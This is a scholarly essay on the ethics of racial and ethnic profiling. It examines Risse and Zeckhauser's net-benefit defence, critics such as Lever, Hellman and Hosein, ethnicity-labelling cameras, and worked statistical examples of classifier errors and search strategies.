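Security is a public good, meaning it benefits everyone in an area whether or not they helped provide it. Societies often spread the burdens of such goods unequally. People who live near an airport put up with the noise of a new runway, conscription often takes only young men, and health officials may quarantine a patient with tuberculosis. Risse and Zeckhauser don't think efficiency alone justifies unequal burdens. It would be wrong to kill someone with an unusual genetic makeup to find a cure for cancer. It also seems wrong to punish the same offence more harshly in neighbourhoods that need more deterrence.

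They describe a reasonably harmonious society, which they call Functioning Reciprocity, where unequal burdens would be fair. It imposes them only under five conditions:

1. The nature of the public good requires unequal burdens.
2. A suitable democratic process imposes them and gives proper weight to everyone's interests.
3. People widely acknowledge the social importance of the good.
4. The state interferes no more than citizens can reasonably be expected to bear, and violates no widely acknowledged rights.
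5. People widely acknowledge that others carry extra burdens for other public goods, and that this arrangement is broadly to society's advantage, though not to every individual's.

In such a society, a conscript has no reasonable complaint even if he never gets back as much as he gave. Risse and Zeckhauser don't think the United States is like this, so they propose another test for less harmonious societies.

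Under Risse and Zeckhauser's net-benefit criterion, the state may impose an extra burden on a group that objects if the group itself gains more than it loses. The gain has to come from the public good that the burden helps provide, because the group cannot count on others to take their turn later. The group need not gain more than other groups do, although a minority that gains less than the majority may ask for something extra. The criterion applies only if sharing the burden equally would be extremely inefficient or impracticable, and if the inequality is the only thing that needs justifying, so it does not cover police abuse.

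The alternative is for the police to pay everyone they screened and did not arrest, so that taxpayers share the burden with the people stopped. Risse and Zeckhauser compare this to an airline that pays passengers $100 for a long delay, which may be fair on average even if some lose more. But they worry that people might try to get themselves stopped, officers might become corrupt, and some citizens might find the payment insulting. They would rather rely on net benefit.

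Risse and Zeckhauser think either net benefit or compensation is enough to answer the complaint about unfair burdens. Lever, in *Racial Profiling and the Political Philosophy of Race*, would allow racial profiling only in very exceptional circumstances, and even then would require compensation, special approval, supervision and accountability.

### What the profiled group is supposed to gain

Risse and Zeckhauser argue that African Americans could gain from profiling on balance, because most crimes by African Americans have African American victims, and the young commit a disproportionate share of these crimes against their elders. They suggest thinking of profiling as a contract between generations, in which innocent young people put up with more stops in return for greater safety over their lifetimes. Parents might also welcome profiling if it deterred their children from crime.

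They illustrate the deterrent effect with a game in which a young man and his friends each decide whether to go straight or join a gang. His payoffs are as follows:

| Policing | His choice | Friends go straight | Friends join a gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | Go straight | 10 | 4 |
| Ineffective | Join a gang | 6 | 8 |
| Effective | Go straight | 10 | 4 |
| Effective | Join a gang | 1 | 2 |

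When policing is ineffective, someone deciding whether to join a gang does best by copying his friends. They can all end up in the gang with a payoff of 8 each, even though each would get 10 if they all went straight. Effective policing reduces the payoff from joining to 1 or 2, so he does better by going straight whatever his friends do. The game explains why a neighbourhood might want effective policing, but that policing need not involve race.

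Lever doubts that using race there would help much. Where most people are Black, looking for a young Black man hardly narrows the search. Risse and Zeckhauser recognise the problem and give their own example. One neighbourhood has 80 members of group X and 20 of group Y, and 10% of each group are criminals. Another has 20 members of X and 80 of Y, and 50% of each group are criminals. Overall, 42% of Y and 18% of X are criminals, but once the police know which neighbourhood someone comes from, they learn nothing more from knowing the person's group.

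They reply that few neighbourhoods are so isolated. Criminals travel, and drug networks cover large areas, so race may still be informative elsewhere. But this reply weakens the claim that profiling benefits the people it targets. If race is useful mainly outside Black neighbourhoods, profiling will mainly protect the people who live outside them. Lever similarly suspects that profiling is more likely to make white neighbourhoods feel secure, and that any reduction in crime against Black people is incidental.

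Many African Americans also reject the self-interest argument, and Risse and Zeckhauser think they have good reason to, given the history of the institutions that would carry out the profiling. Imposing profiling on them for their own good would be paternalistic. So where self-interest is the only justification, Risse and Zeckhauser require democratic endorsement by the affected communities, along with steps to reduce police abuse and a sustained dialogue about other concerns.

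But when profiling also protects other people, Risse and Zeckhauser think a net benefit can override a group's opposition, because the state is no longer acting only for the group's own good. Profiling nearly always protects people outside the group, so in practice this requirement gives communities little power to refuse it.

### People who don't gain

Even if a group gains on balance, some of its members may not. Risse and Zeckhauser return to Elmo Randolph, the dentist whom troopers stopped more than fifty times, and imagine that every stop was free of abuse. They still find it hard to tell a plausible story in which the stops benefited him or his Black neighbours.

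Risse and Zeckhauser set a higher bar, which they call strong urgency, for people like Randolph. They imagine a Black neighbourhood where crime has driven out legitimate business and drawn in young men, and whose criminals also operate in other areas. If profiling in those areas worked better than anything else at the same cost, they think it would be reasonable to ask Black people who were just passing through to put up with the extra stops. Randolph would be unlucky, but the police would not be treating him unfairly. They leave the required degree of urgency to judgement.

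Risse and Zeckhauser concede that the net-benefit argument doesn't work for the security screening of Arabs, because they can't see how special scrutiny would benefit Arabs disproportionately. Strictly, their criterion requires only a net gain, not a disproportionate one. But a hijacking threatens passengers of every background, so Arabs would get roughly the same small reduction in risk as everyone else while being searched far more often, and would probably lose overall.

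Risse and Zeckhauser consider an indirect benefit to the Arab community, which would be spared great pain if an attack by Arab hijackers were prevented. They don't think this is enough to remove the complaint. Compensation or strong urgency might still justify the screening, but they don't argue for either in this case.

### Further conditions

Risse and Zeckhauser state some of their other conditions only in footnotes. To be even-handed, a police force that stops Black drivers in white areas because they seem out of place should also be willing to stop white drivers in Black areas who are probably there to buy drugs. Everyone must also be able to learn the reasoning behind the practice, and members of targeted groups in particular should understand that being investigated does not make them suspects.

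This second requirement may conflict with effective policing. Mogensen describes a computerised system that American airports introduced in the 1990s to screen for terrorists. The authorities never released most details of its profile, although the Justice Department insisted that it did not include race. A police force can explain in general terms why it profiles without publishing every criterion, but outsiders then have to trust what it says about the criteria.

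Finally, Risse and Zeckhauser want police to look for less harmful methods even where profiling is justified. They suggest an electronic card on Randolph's car that would let officers see from a distance that someone had already checked him. When the less harmful method costs more, they are inclined to think that a net benefit is still enough to justify profiling, though they hesitate if the extra cost is slight and the relief to the group is large.

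### Why not search everyone?

Searching everyone would remove the inequality. Kennedy proposed this for airports, and Risse and Zeckhauser reply that airports are a special case, because relatively few people pass through them and passengers can prepare for a search. Police cannot search everyone on a highway or a city street. Risse and Zeckhauser also think searching everyone raises a separate fairness problem, because it would mean searching many people whose race is good evidence of their innocence.

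Risse and Zeckhauser's main reply is that the extra money needed to achieve the same security without using race would be better spent on eradicating racism. They think African Americans would be better off even if only part of it went towards this. But nothing in their proposal makes a government spend the savings that way. If it cut taxes instead, minorities would be profiled without the spending on racism that was meant to benefit them.

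Automation may also make X much smaller. Capers (2016), in *Race, Technology, and the Future of Policing*, proposes scanning everybody for concealed weapons. The scanners detect terahertz radiation, which people emit and guns block, so they can find a weapon without a stop or a frisk. New York's police had received one by 2013. Capers, a law professor and former prosecutor, notes that the city's officers found roughly one firearm per 1,000 stops between 2004 and 2012.

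Capers would add widespread cameras, face recognition and access to personal data, and accepts that many people would lose privacy. If the scanners work well enough, searching everyone for guns becomes practicable, and the main drawback is lost privacy rather than police spending. Capers doesn't report a trial, so the proposal doesn't show that X would be small. But it does show that the objection to searching everyone depends on the technology of 2004, and that a scanner can search for a weapon without inferring anyone's ethnicity.

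### Two systems on one checklist

Suppose a police camera labels every face on a street by ethnicity and alerts officers whenever the label matches the one ethnicity that the police associate with a certain crime. Radiya-Dixit and Djanegara (2023), in *Race and Surveillance Brief*, mention a similar real case, the use of facial recognition to target Uyghurs in China.

A shop camera could log each customer's apparent ethnicity for marketing. The Italian company Almax was already selling something similar in 2012, a mannequin with a camera in its eye. Daily Research News Online's *Facial Recognition for Dummies* (2012) reported that the mannequin determined shoppers' age, gender and race without storing images or identifying anyone. Lee reported for the technology site Engadget that one store found many of its customers after 4 pm were Asian and placed Chinese-speaking staff by the entrance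 at that time.

| Condition | Police camera | Shop camera |
|---|---|---|
| Provides security as a public good | Meets it if the target is serious crime | Fails |
| Is not pejorative discrimination | Intent unknown, effect disputed | Unknown until the shop uses the log |
| Justifies any unequal burden by reciprocity, net benefit or compensation | Unknown without figures on victims and stops | No public good to justify one |
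| Meets strong urgency for people who don't gain | Fails in routine use | Fails |
| Uses ethnicity only with other evidence | Fails | Does not apply, as nobody is under suspicion |
| Is even-handed | Fails if set to one group | Meets it if it logs everyone |
| Comes with a public explanation | Unknown, and police may prefer secrecy | Often fails |
| Has no less harmful substitute | Unknown without a comparison | Probably fails |
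| Has community endorsement, if self-interest is the only justification | Fails unless the community has agreed | Fails unless customers have agreed |

The police camera fails Risse and Zeckhauser's conditions partly because of its design. They call it absurd to use race as the only criterion, since police would investigate people who are probably innocent judging by other evidence and ignore people who are much more likely to be guilty. An alert based on ethnicity alone would lead police to make both mistakes. Setting the camera to detect one group also gives everyone else the "free crime" that Risse and Zeckhauser warn against. The police could correct these faults by requiring other evidence and by including majority groups wherever those groups are more likely to offend.

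Wrong labels are harder to deal with. The self-interest argument is that members of a group will gain more than they lose, but this offers little to someone whom the software has placed in the group by mistake. That person is in much the same position as Randolph. In the invented city described earlier, roughly three flags in four were wrong. With error rates like these, most of the people burdened would be from outside the group, and the police would have to show strong urgency to justify burdening them.

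Whether the group itself gains depends on the crime and on whether the alerts reduce it. Using alerts against robberies within a neighbourhood might pass the test, while using them against terrorism raises the same difficulty as the screening of Arabs. The police would have to publish who the victims are, how much crime the alerts prevent and how often officers stop innocent people, because nobody can settle the question by inspecting the software.

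Compensation would work for people whom officers stop and release. But people whom officers only watch after an alert would never know it had happened, and the police would have to identify them before paying them.

The shop camera fails the first condition, so the argument gives it no direct support. Risse and Zeckhauser say that their conclusions don't bear directly on the use of race in other areas, such as employment. They point out that police provide a public good and often have to choose quickly or from large numbers of people. Elsewhere there is usually a strong case for finding out more about the individual. A shop uses the camera to increase its own sales and has plenty of time to plan. It could ask customers which language they prefer, which would also be more reliable, since someone labelled "Asian" may not speak Chinese.

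Shops might not tell customers about such systems either. World Privacy Forum's *Still a One-Way Mirror Society* repeats an earlier warning that shops' digital signs were collecting data on people's characteristics with little or no disclosure, and that the most sophisticated signs changed what they displayed according to the viewer's age, gender or ethnicity.

The shop camera may still be justified, since an anonymous count of customers may do far less harm than a police alert and may burden no group more than another. But its defenders need a different argument, such as the customers' consent or evidence that the count is harmless. They also have to consider whether it is used to deny people access to services, a part of the definition of pejorative discrimination that matters less for police stops. Using the camera's log to decide when to add Chinese-speaking staff denies nobody a service,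 but using it to withhold discounts from one group might.

Risse and Zeckhauser defend police action that protects the public. A shop owner who uses the camera against shoplifters might call that security, but a guard who follows customers because of their ethnicity mainly protects the owner's stock. To rely on Risse and Zeckhauser's argument, the owner would have to show that the ethnic group gains more from reduced theft than it loses by having its members followed, which seems unlikely.

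## Whether background injustice weakens or strengthens the case against profiling

Risse and Zeckhauser agree with most of their critics that American society treats Black people unjustly. They think this injustice makes profiling easier to justify, because it explains most of the harm that people blame on profiling. The critics think it makes profiling harder to justify, because the police are adding to the burdens of people whom society has already wronged.

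### Lever's first objections

In *Why Racial Profiling Is Hard to Justify* (2005), Lever's two main objections to Risse and Zeckhauser were that profiling adds to racism as well as reflecting it, and that racism makes even minor harms harder to bear and therefore harder to justify.

Profiling publicly links Black people with crime. Lever expects this to strengthen white prejudice and to remind Black people of the claims about their innate criminality once used to justify their subordination. She compares profiling with flashing. A man who exposes himself frightens women far more than the sight alone would, because in a sexist society the act carries a threat. Lever regards flashing as a form of sexism, and denies that the fear it causes merely expresses some other harm. She sees profiling as a form of racism in the same way.

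Lever also disputes that the added harm is small. Risse and Zeckhauser list resentment, hurt and lost trust, but she thinks a Black driver who is stopped may also fear violence or death, even if the officer is polite. She argues that suffering racism partly means putting up with such harms as an ordinary part of life, and that profiling gives them "an official seal".

Lever asks why, if a search is a minor burden, the police shouldn't search people at random so that innocent white people share it. She thinks this would be reasonable where racism has caused much of the crime among minorities, since white people have benefited from that racism.

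### Risse's reply and Lever's concession

Risse replied in 2007, defending the central arguments of his paper with Zeckhauser. According to Lever (2007), he corrected her on one important point. She had assumed that he and Zeckhauser were trying to separate profiling from racism, so that it would count against them if profiling was racist. But they had already said that their argument would survive even if profiling made up a large part of American racism. A practice can be racist even if most of the harm people feel when they encounter it comes from other racist practices.

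Risse also stressed the claims of crime victims, who would have a complaint if the state didn't try hard to protect them. Lever takes this seriously and cites research from the 1990s that put a Black American male's lifetime risk of being murdered as high as 1 in 21, compared with 1 in 131 for a white male.

Lever conceded that she had misread the 2004 paper, but found the corrected position strange. Risse and Zeckhauser say that people can support both profiling and far-reaching measures against racial inequality. If profiling is racist, a government that did both would be practising one form of racism while paying to reduce others. Lever points out that American courts often protect basic rights by denying the police the most efficient way of catching criminals, and she asks why racial equality shouldn't limit the police too. If the aim is to help Black victims, she would rather the police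 treated Black people as potential victims than as potential offenders.

Risse and Lever also disagree about how white people would react to being profiled by the police. Risse thinks they don't mind, and takes this as evidence that racism causes most of the harm to Black people. Lever thinks Risse has asked the wrong question, because white people may not mind being classed as white but may well mind belonging to a group that the police consider especially prone to crime.

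Lever later developed this point with an imaginary case. Suppose white people were much more likely than others to drive drunk, and the police started stopping white drivers who left pubs. She expects passionate protests, with people demanding proof that the policy worked and asking why the police hadn't tried something else. She thinks the sniper case is a poor guide because serial killers are rare and very few people fit the profile, whereas the drunk-driving profile would threaten huge numbers of innocent people. The drunk-driving profile might even create a prejudice, since the statistics wouldn't show why whiteness and drunk driving were linked, and people might conclude that something about being white was the cause.

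Neither Lever nor Risse has tested their guess. If Lever is right, profiling does some harm even where there is no background racism, and Risse and Zeckhauser have to count that harm fully against it. But the harm to Black people would then depend less on racism than many opponents of profiling suppose.

Lever doubts that anyone can reliably sort harms into expressive and non-expressive ones. Risse and Zeckhauser use torture as a clear case of non-expressive harm, but Lever recalls the Argentine journalist Jacobo Timerman's story of a woman whose torturers led her to believe that they were hurting her partly because she was Jewish. She was not Jewish, and she protested in vain. Antisemitism affected what she suffered, although most of the harm presumably came from the torture itself. A policymaker can avoid having to sort harms by comparing how people fare with and without profiling.

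### Whether the same harm can count for more

Lever's main argument in 2007 is about how much weight to give the harm of profiling. Risse and Zeckhauser consider racism only as the baseline for measuring how much harm profiling adds, not in deciding how much weight that added harm should get.

At the 2006 symposium where Risse and Lever debated, the philosopher Sally Haslanger challenged this with an example that Lever adopts. If a hospital doesn't have enough sterile gloves, staff should give special consideration to patients with weak immune systems, who can die from infections that would hardly trouble anyone else. Lever concludes that background conditions can affect the weight of a harm, and that racism therefore raises the standard that profiling has to meet.

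The example shows that the same treatment can harm a vulnerable person more. But Risse and Zeckhauser's concept of incremental harm already includes this extra harm. A utilitarian would also give the gloves to the patients most likely to die.

Lever disagrees with a utilitarian only if she makes the stronger claim that an equal harm matters more when it falls on people whom society has wronged. The gloves example doesn't support that claim, because the patients with weak immune systems stand to suffer more harm than the others. Lever supports it separately by arguing that we have duties to remove unjust inequalities and to avoid worsening those we can't remove.

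Even the stronger claim doesn't always count against profiling, as an invented example shows. Suppose profiling does 10 units of harm, all of it to a Black minority, and prevents 12 units of harm from crime. With equal weights, profiling comes out ahead. Now suppose that each unit counts one and a half times when it falls on the minority, so that the harm of profiling rises to 15. The benefit depends on whom profiling protects:

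| Harm prevented for the minority | Harm prevented for others | Weighted benefit | Weighted harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 15 | Profiling fails |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 15 | Profiling passes |

The extra weight makes it crucial to know who benefits. Lever doubts that Black neighbourhoods gain much, so she would expect a result closer to the first row. But if Risse and Zeckhauser are right that the profiled group gains most, giving its members extra weight strengthens the case for profiling.

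Lever adds that background injustice should make people more sceptical about why a government chose a policy, how good its evidence is, what alternatives it considered and whether the police will apply the policy fairly. A utilitarian can accept all of this, since it concerns how far to trust the estimates and requires no special weights.

Neither side gave up its main conclusion. Risse thought profiling might be justifiable as a normal part of police work, and Lever thought it could not be, though she would allow it in exceptional circumstances under special controls.

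### When added harm becomes background

If profiling turned latent prejudice against Arabs in the United States into open stigma after September 11, 2001, their case supports Lever's claim that profiling adds to racism. Risse and Zeckhauser thought the attacks were too traumatic for this case to be compared with others.

The philosopher Adam Hosein describes the same period in more detail, discussing Arab, Middle Eastern, Muslim and South Asian Americans, who had not typically lived apart from other Americans or been much poorer than them. After the attacks, the Justice Department set out to question 8,000 young Arab men whom it did not consider suspects, and the FBI used community events to spy on mosques. By 2014, only 30% of white Americans were confident that an Arab American would be suitable for an important role in government.

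We can't tell from these facts which effects came from profiling and which came from the attacks, so Risse and Zeckhauser's answer still has some force. But the case shows a problem with treating background injustice as fixed, because profiling may change it.

Suppose racism causes a minority 60 units of harm a year. The police start profiling, which adds 10 units a year for as long as it continues. Each year of profiling also creates stigma that does 2 units of harm in every later year. After ten years, the background harm has risen from 60 to 80 units a year, and the total is 90. Someone who then considers a ban, and holds the background harm at 80, will conclude that profiling adds only 10 units. But if profiling had never begun, the total would still be 60, so profiling has added 30.

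If a government is considering a ban at that point, 10 is the right figure for what the ban would save immediately, but the government should also count the further stigma that the ban would prevent. A government that hasn't started profiling should count all the stigma that profiling is likely to create. Risse and Zeckhauser's method can account for this only if they compare the futures with and without profiling over many years, instead of imagining an overnight change.

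### Burdens that build on earlier wrongs

Hellman, the legal scholar who objects to the message that profiling sends, also argues against compounding injustice, which means making people who have been wronged worse off because of the effects of that wrong. In *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, Hellman (2017) discusses a 1969 American case about paper workers. Their employer had once reserved the better jobs for white people, and its seniority system still favoured those who had held them. A court prohibited the system because it carried earlier discrimination into the present.

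Hellman (2021), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that if an action will compound an earlier injustice, that is a reason against it. The principle applies to profiling if discrimination has raised the crime rate in a minority, as Risse and Zeckhauser think plausible. Police who use that crime rate to pick out an innocent Black driver make him worse off because of what discrimination has done to his group. This is true even if the stop causes only a small part of his resentment.

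Risse and Zeckhauser think that the right response to such crime is to remove its causes, and that the police may meanwhile keep using the crime rate as statistical evidence. On Hellman's principle, the police have a reason not to use that rate, even when it is accurate. She distinguishes data that past injustice has made inaccurate, such as arrest figures inflated by biased policing, from data that accurately record what injustice has done to people. Collecting better data helps only with the inaccurate kind.

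Spending more on racial equality wouldn't fully answer the objection either. Hellman (2020) suggested that past injustice might require people today to build fairer institutions, require them to compensate victims, or limit how they may treat victims now. A government could spend generously on schools and compensation and still violate that limit by profiling drivers in roadside stops.

The best reply is that the reason not to compound injustice is only one among others. The 1969 court made an exception for effects that "safety and efficiency require", and defenders of profiling say it makes people safer. Many victims of crime also belong to the wronged group. If discrimination raised the crime rate in their neighbourhood, it harms them too when the police fail to protect them. Hellman could answer that imposing a burden is worse than failing to prevent one, much as Risse and Zeckhauser say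 failing to prevent a crime is not an attack on the victim. Even so, a large enough gain in safety might outweigh the reason not to compound injustice.

### What a stop tells people

Hellman's other argument is about what profiling communicates. A police force may mean only that one group commits a certain crime more often. But as Mogensen explains her view, this statement matches a familiar stereotype, so in the United States it also conveys something like "blacks are naturally disposed to be criminals". Her key premise is that a policy's meaning depends on the surrounding culture as well as on what officials intend.

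Risse and Zeckhauser might reply that the public explanation they require would correct the message. It might help, but people have heard the stereotype all their lives and may not believe the government's account. Mogensen raises a more serious difficulty, which is that profiling seems to convey no message if the public never learns about it.

Bou-Habib (2011), in *Racial Profiling and Background Injustice*, asks why profiling seems worse when the group has already suffered injustice. He considers three explanations and finds problems with two of them. One is that other people are responsible for the injustice that raised the group's crime rate, which resembles Lever's point about who should bear the burden of searches. The other is that profiling makes background injustice vivid and so causes resentment, which is close to Risse and Zeckhauser's account of expressive harm.

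Bou-Habib prefers a third explanation, based on humiliation. When police search a Black man's car beside a busy road, passing drivers may take him for a criminal, and he can't stop them seeing him that way. In Bou-Habib's view, the humiliation lies in being put in this position, whether or not the man feels resentment.

Sykes (2023) notes that Bou-Habib assumes an idealised form of profiling. The police have no racist attitudes, don't harass anyone, treat all groups alike, and impose no more on innocent members of the profiled group than those members gain in protection (the net-benefit criterion). If humiliation is still a problem under these assumptions, meeting that criterion doesn't remove it.

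Police could answer much of Bou-Habib's objection by searching people out of sight. They could do this in a closed room at an airport, but it is hard to do on a highway. Moving a driver somewhere private would also make the stop longer and probably more frightening.

Hosein further objects that a state acts unjustly if its treatment of a group gives members good grounds to believe that it gives their rights and interests substantially less weight than other people's. People with this belief, which he calls a sense of inferior political status, are less likely to use their rights. For example, Black Americans who distrust the police are less likely to report crimes committed against them. They may also come to see the state as something that acts on them rather than on their behalf.

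Hosein requires the belief to be reasonable, meaning supported by the person's evidence. Some American Christians feel like second-class citizens because courthouses won't display their symbols. Hosein thinks they have no complaint of injustice, since the state generally represents their interests well. Black Americans have much stronger evidence, including police brutality and harsher sentences for the same crimes.

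Hosein argues that, given that history, they can reasonably suspect that profiling relies on stereotypes. The government can't easily prove otherwise, because the arrest figures partly reflect earlier profiling. Even if they accept the statistics, they can reasonably see profiling as one more case in which the state treats their race as a sign of something bad, to their disadvantage. White men have no comparable history, so profiling them in a sniper hunt gives them no such grounds.

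Hosein also argues that profiling itself is partly to blame, not just the history. Segregation expressed contempt for Black people only because of wider racial inequality, but nobody would conclude that it did little to damage their relationship with the state. The background determines what people can reasonably infer from a policy, but the policy still gives them new grounds for the inference.

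Defenders of profiling can reply that failing to protect Black neighbourhoods from crime also suggests that the state discounts their residents' interests. Hosein would instead protect them by random screening, such as a roadblock that stops every third driver. Outsiders could check that this was fair by comparing each group's share of the stops with its share of the population, without knowing the true crime rates.

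But random screening may need many more searches to find the same number of offenders. Hosein answers that defenders of profiling can't easily call a search a small burden when minorities bear it and a massive one when everybody does. This is a good answer about the burden on the people searched, but it doesn't reduce the police time needed. Hosein accepts that the burden of random screening could in principle be great enough to justify an unjust policy, but only if the threat were very serious and no less unjust method would work.

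### Choosing rules without knowing one's race

The philosopher Jeffrey Reiman approaches the question through John Rawls's original position, a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will be in it, so they can't favour their own race. Reiman first supposes that the society has no racism, and concludes that profiling would then be just if it was likely to help control crime and officers carried it out quickly and respectfully.

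Reiman reaches a stricter conclusion for a society with racism. He rejects the argument that the harms of profiling are modest because they are expressive, and warns that profiling may lead to rights violations by increasing racist attitudes and practices. Someone choosing in the original position has to allow for the possibility of being one of the victims. He would still permit profiling, but only under special supervision and only to help catch dangerous criminals.

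His argument depends on the premise that profiling could make racism worse. Risse and Zeckhauser can reply that the people choosing in the original position might also turn out to be victims of a crime that profiling would have prevented. The choice then depends on the size of each risk, which can't be determined from the original position.

Supervision can restrain officers, but it has little effect on what other people conclude when they see whom the police stop. Limiting profiling to searches for dangerous criminals may do more, because people would see fewer stops.

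### The platinum-blonde case

Williams objects to profiling platinum blondes even if they have a higher rate of a sexually transmitted disease. This objection presents a different challenge, because platinum blondes are not an oppressed group. Its key premise is that even a useful statistical association between a group and a problem does not by itself justify treating the group's members differently.

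Risse and Zeckhauser say that screening African Americans disproportionately for certain genetic diseases would not benefit society as a whole the way profiling does. Williams's case is harder for them to dismiss because it involves an infectious disease, and finding and treating an infectious disease protects other people too.

Their better reply is that, outside policing, there is usually time to learn more about the individual. A doctor can learn far more by asking a patient about exposure to the disease and offering a test than by looking at hair colour. Doctors also routinely offer tests to people in high-risk groups, which seems acceptable when patients can refuse. The case may therefore show only that hair colour is a poor basis for medical decisions, or that doctors shouldn't force tests on people. It would count against police profiling only if profiling by hair colour seemed just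 as wrong when officials had no time to ask questions and no better evidence.

### If most of the harm does come from racism

If Risse and Zeckhauser are right that most of the harm of profiling would not exist without background racism, then critics are wrong to blame profiling for all the distress people feel when the police stop them. Their claim doesn't affect Williams's case, which involves no background injustice, though that case is probably the weakest of the objections for other reasons.

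The arguments from compounding injustice, demeaning messages, humiliation and inferior political status all still stand, because each starts from the premise that society has already wronged the group. That premise is easier to accept if background racism is as serious as Risse and Zeckhauser say. Lever's and Reiman's claim that profiling makes racism worse is also compatible with Risse and Zeckhauser's view, but its strength depends on how much worse, which none of the four has measured.

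Most of these arguments leave room for exceptions. Hellman's principle can be outweighed, and Lever, Reiman and Hosein would allow profiling in rare cases. But Hosein gives a reason for making prohibition the general rule. He thinks a ban would visibly commit the state to not using race against Black Americans and the other groups he discusses, which would help build trust. Case-by-case permission could not offer the same assurance, because officials could use race again whenever it seemed useful.

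## Whether inferred ethnicity helps to find offenders

Lever, Reiman and Hosein would allow profiling in rare cases. This makes sense only if profiling reduces crime, which Risse and Zeckhauser assume. Software that infers ethnicity has to reduce crime even though its labels are sometimes wrong and very few of the people it is used on are offenders.

### The risk ratio

Risse and Zeckhauser give the example of a witness whose evidence makes it 60% likely that a Black man committed a crime, in a place where Black men make up 25% of the population. A randomly chosen Black man is then 60/25 = 2.4 times as likely to be guilty as a randomly chosen member of the population. The group's share of the population matters as much as the evidence. If Black men made up 60% of the population, the ratio would be 1, and searching them first would achieve nothing.

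In a case like this, software could preserve most of the advantage. Suppose investigators run a classifier with 90% sensitivity and specificity on footage of everyone who was nearby. It flags 30% of the people, and there is a 58% chance that the offender is among them, so the ratio is still 1.9. But there is a 42% chance that the offender is among the people the investigators set aside, which is roughly how the Washington snipers got through the roadblocks.

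Routine searches don't start from a witness's description, so the ratio depends on crime rates, which vary from place to place. Risse and Zeckhauser point out that crimes within Black neighbourhoods are irrelevant to whom the police should stop in a mostly white area. Even where the ratio is high, they wouldn't search only the likeliest group, because this would give everyone else "free crime". They add that terrorists would recruit from whichever groups security staff ignored.

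### A million people

In a hypothetical population of a million people, 10% belong to group G. Two in every 1,000 members of G commit a certain crime, compared with one in every 1,000 other people, so there are 200 offenders in G and 900 outside it. The police use a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity to identify members of G, and check everyone it flags.

The classifier flags 90,000 members of G and 90,000 people outside it. If its mistakes are unrelated to who offends, the flagged people include 180 offenders from G and 90 from outside it.

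| Whom the police check | People checked | Offenders among them | Offenders per 1,000 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| People picked at random | 180,000 | 198 | 1.1 |
| People the classifier flags | 180,000 | 270 | 1.5 |
| All members of G, with perfect labels | 100,000 | 200 | 2.0 |

The classifier therefore helps a little, leading the police to 72 more offenders than they would find by checking the same number of people at random. But 99.85% of the people it flags are innocent, and it misses 830 of the 1,100 offenders. An innocent member of G is nine times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person outside G.

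Wrong labels remove more than half of the advantage that perfect labels would give the police, because half of the people flagged don't belong to G. The loss is greater for smaller groups. If G made up 2% of the population, the same classifier would keep only about a seventh of the advantage. Better software would fix this, but even with perfect labels the police would find only 2 offenders per 1,000 people flagged, because only 2 in 1,000 members of G are offenders.

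The flags would be more useful if the groups' rates of offending differed more. If ten in every 1,000 members of G were offenders, the police would find 5.5 offenders per 1,000 people flagged, compared with 1.9 per 1,000 people chosen at random. More than 99% of the people flagged would still be innocent.

### Catching more offenders without reducing crime

The table counts offenders caught, but a police force also wants to prevent crime. The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt argues in *Against Prediction* that profiling can increase crime even when it is based on accurate figures. His argument depends on elasticity, meaning how much a group's offending changes when the police search its members more or less often. Overall crime may rise if the profiled group hardly responds to extra searches while everyone else offends much more when searched less. Shalizi suggests in *The Bactra Review* that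 a minority might respond less because its members have few legal ways to earn a living.

The same invented population shows how this could happen. Suppose the police can search 100,000 people and begin by searching 10% of each group. They then double the search rate for G, which leaves fewer searches for everyone else. Assume that every 10% change in a group's search rate changes offending by 1% in G and by 3% in the rest of the population.

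| | Equal search rates | Profiling |
|---|---|---|
| Share of G searched | 10% | 20% |
| Share of others searched | 10% | 8.9% |
| Offenders in G | 200 | 180 |
| Offenders outside G | 900 | 930 |
| Total offenders | 1,100 | 1,110 |
| Offenders caught | 110 | 119 |

In this example, profiling increases crime, even though it appears to succeed because the police catch more offenders. This result depends on the assumed elasticities. If both groups responded at the 3% rate, profiling would reduce the number of offenders to 1,070. Because G's crime rate is twice as high as other people's, profiling increases crime here only if other people are more than twice as responsive as members of G.

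*Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, a reply to Harcourt that Cambridge published online in 2018, argues that profiling is always efficient if the police implement it properly. This is hard to dispute in one sense, since police who knew the elasticities (how much each group's offending changes when police search it more or less often) could use ethnicity to search a group less often when that would prevent more crime. But police rarely know them, and Harcourt concedes that the data on police searches contain no measure of elasticity or of how often different groups offend. Moskos, who reviewed Harcourt's book, found its argument more intriguing in theory than in practice.

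The available evidence on elasticity goes against Harcourt. *Understanding the Effects of Anti-Profiling Policies* (2010) examined New Jersey after a profiling scandal led the police to change their methods. Arrests of minorities for vehicle theft fell by an estimated 16% to 33% a year, and thefts rose in areas where minorities lived. The paper found no sign that minorities responded to policing differently from other people.

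This is also some of the best support for Risse and Zeckhauser's claim that minorities benefit from the policing directed at them. It shows what happens when police make fewer arrests in a community, but it does not show that they need race to decide whom to stop there. A force could keep up the same level of policing and choose whom to stop on other grounds.

Terrorists may adapt more deliberately than car thieves. In *Muslim Profiles Post 9/11* (2006), Harcourt found no empirical evidence that ethnic profiling prevents terrorism or makes it worse. He feared that groups would recruit outside the profile or change their methods. After airports installed metal detectors in 1973, hijackings fell sharply, but bombings, assassinations and hostage-taking rose by proportionally more. This is only an analogy, because metal detectors don't select people by ethnicity, but it shows that a measure can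 reduce the attacks it targets without reducing terrorism overall.

### How often to check the same person

The same people pass cameras and checkpoints repeatedly. In *Strong profiling not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, Press worked out how a security service should choose whom to check in that situation. He assumed that the service is looking for one offender among N people, knows the exact probability p that each person is the offender, and recognises the offender on checking them. Each person has a probability q of being picked at each check, and the service keeps no record of whom it has already cleared.

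If person i is the offender, the service will need 1/q checks on average to find them. Weighting this by the probability that each person is the offender gives

expected number of checks = p₁/q₁ + p₂/q₂ + ... + p_N/q_N

Suppose the service checks people in proportion to their risk, so that each q equals p. Every term is then 1, and the total is N. If it instead picks everyone equally often, each q is 1/N, and the total is again N. Profiling in proportion to risk is therefore no better than picking people at random, because the service wastes effort rechecking the same innocent high-risk people.

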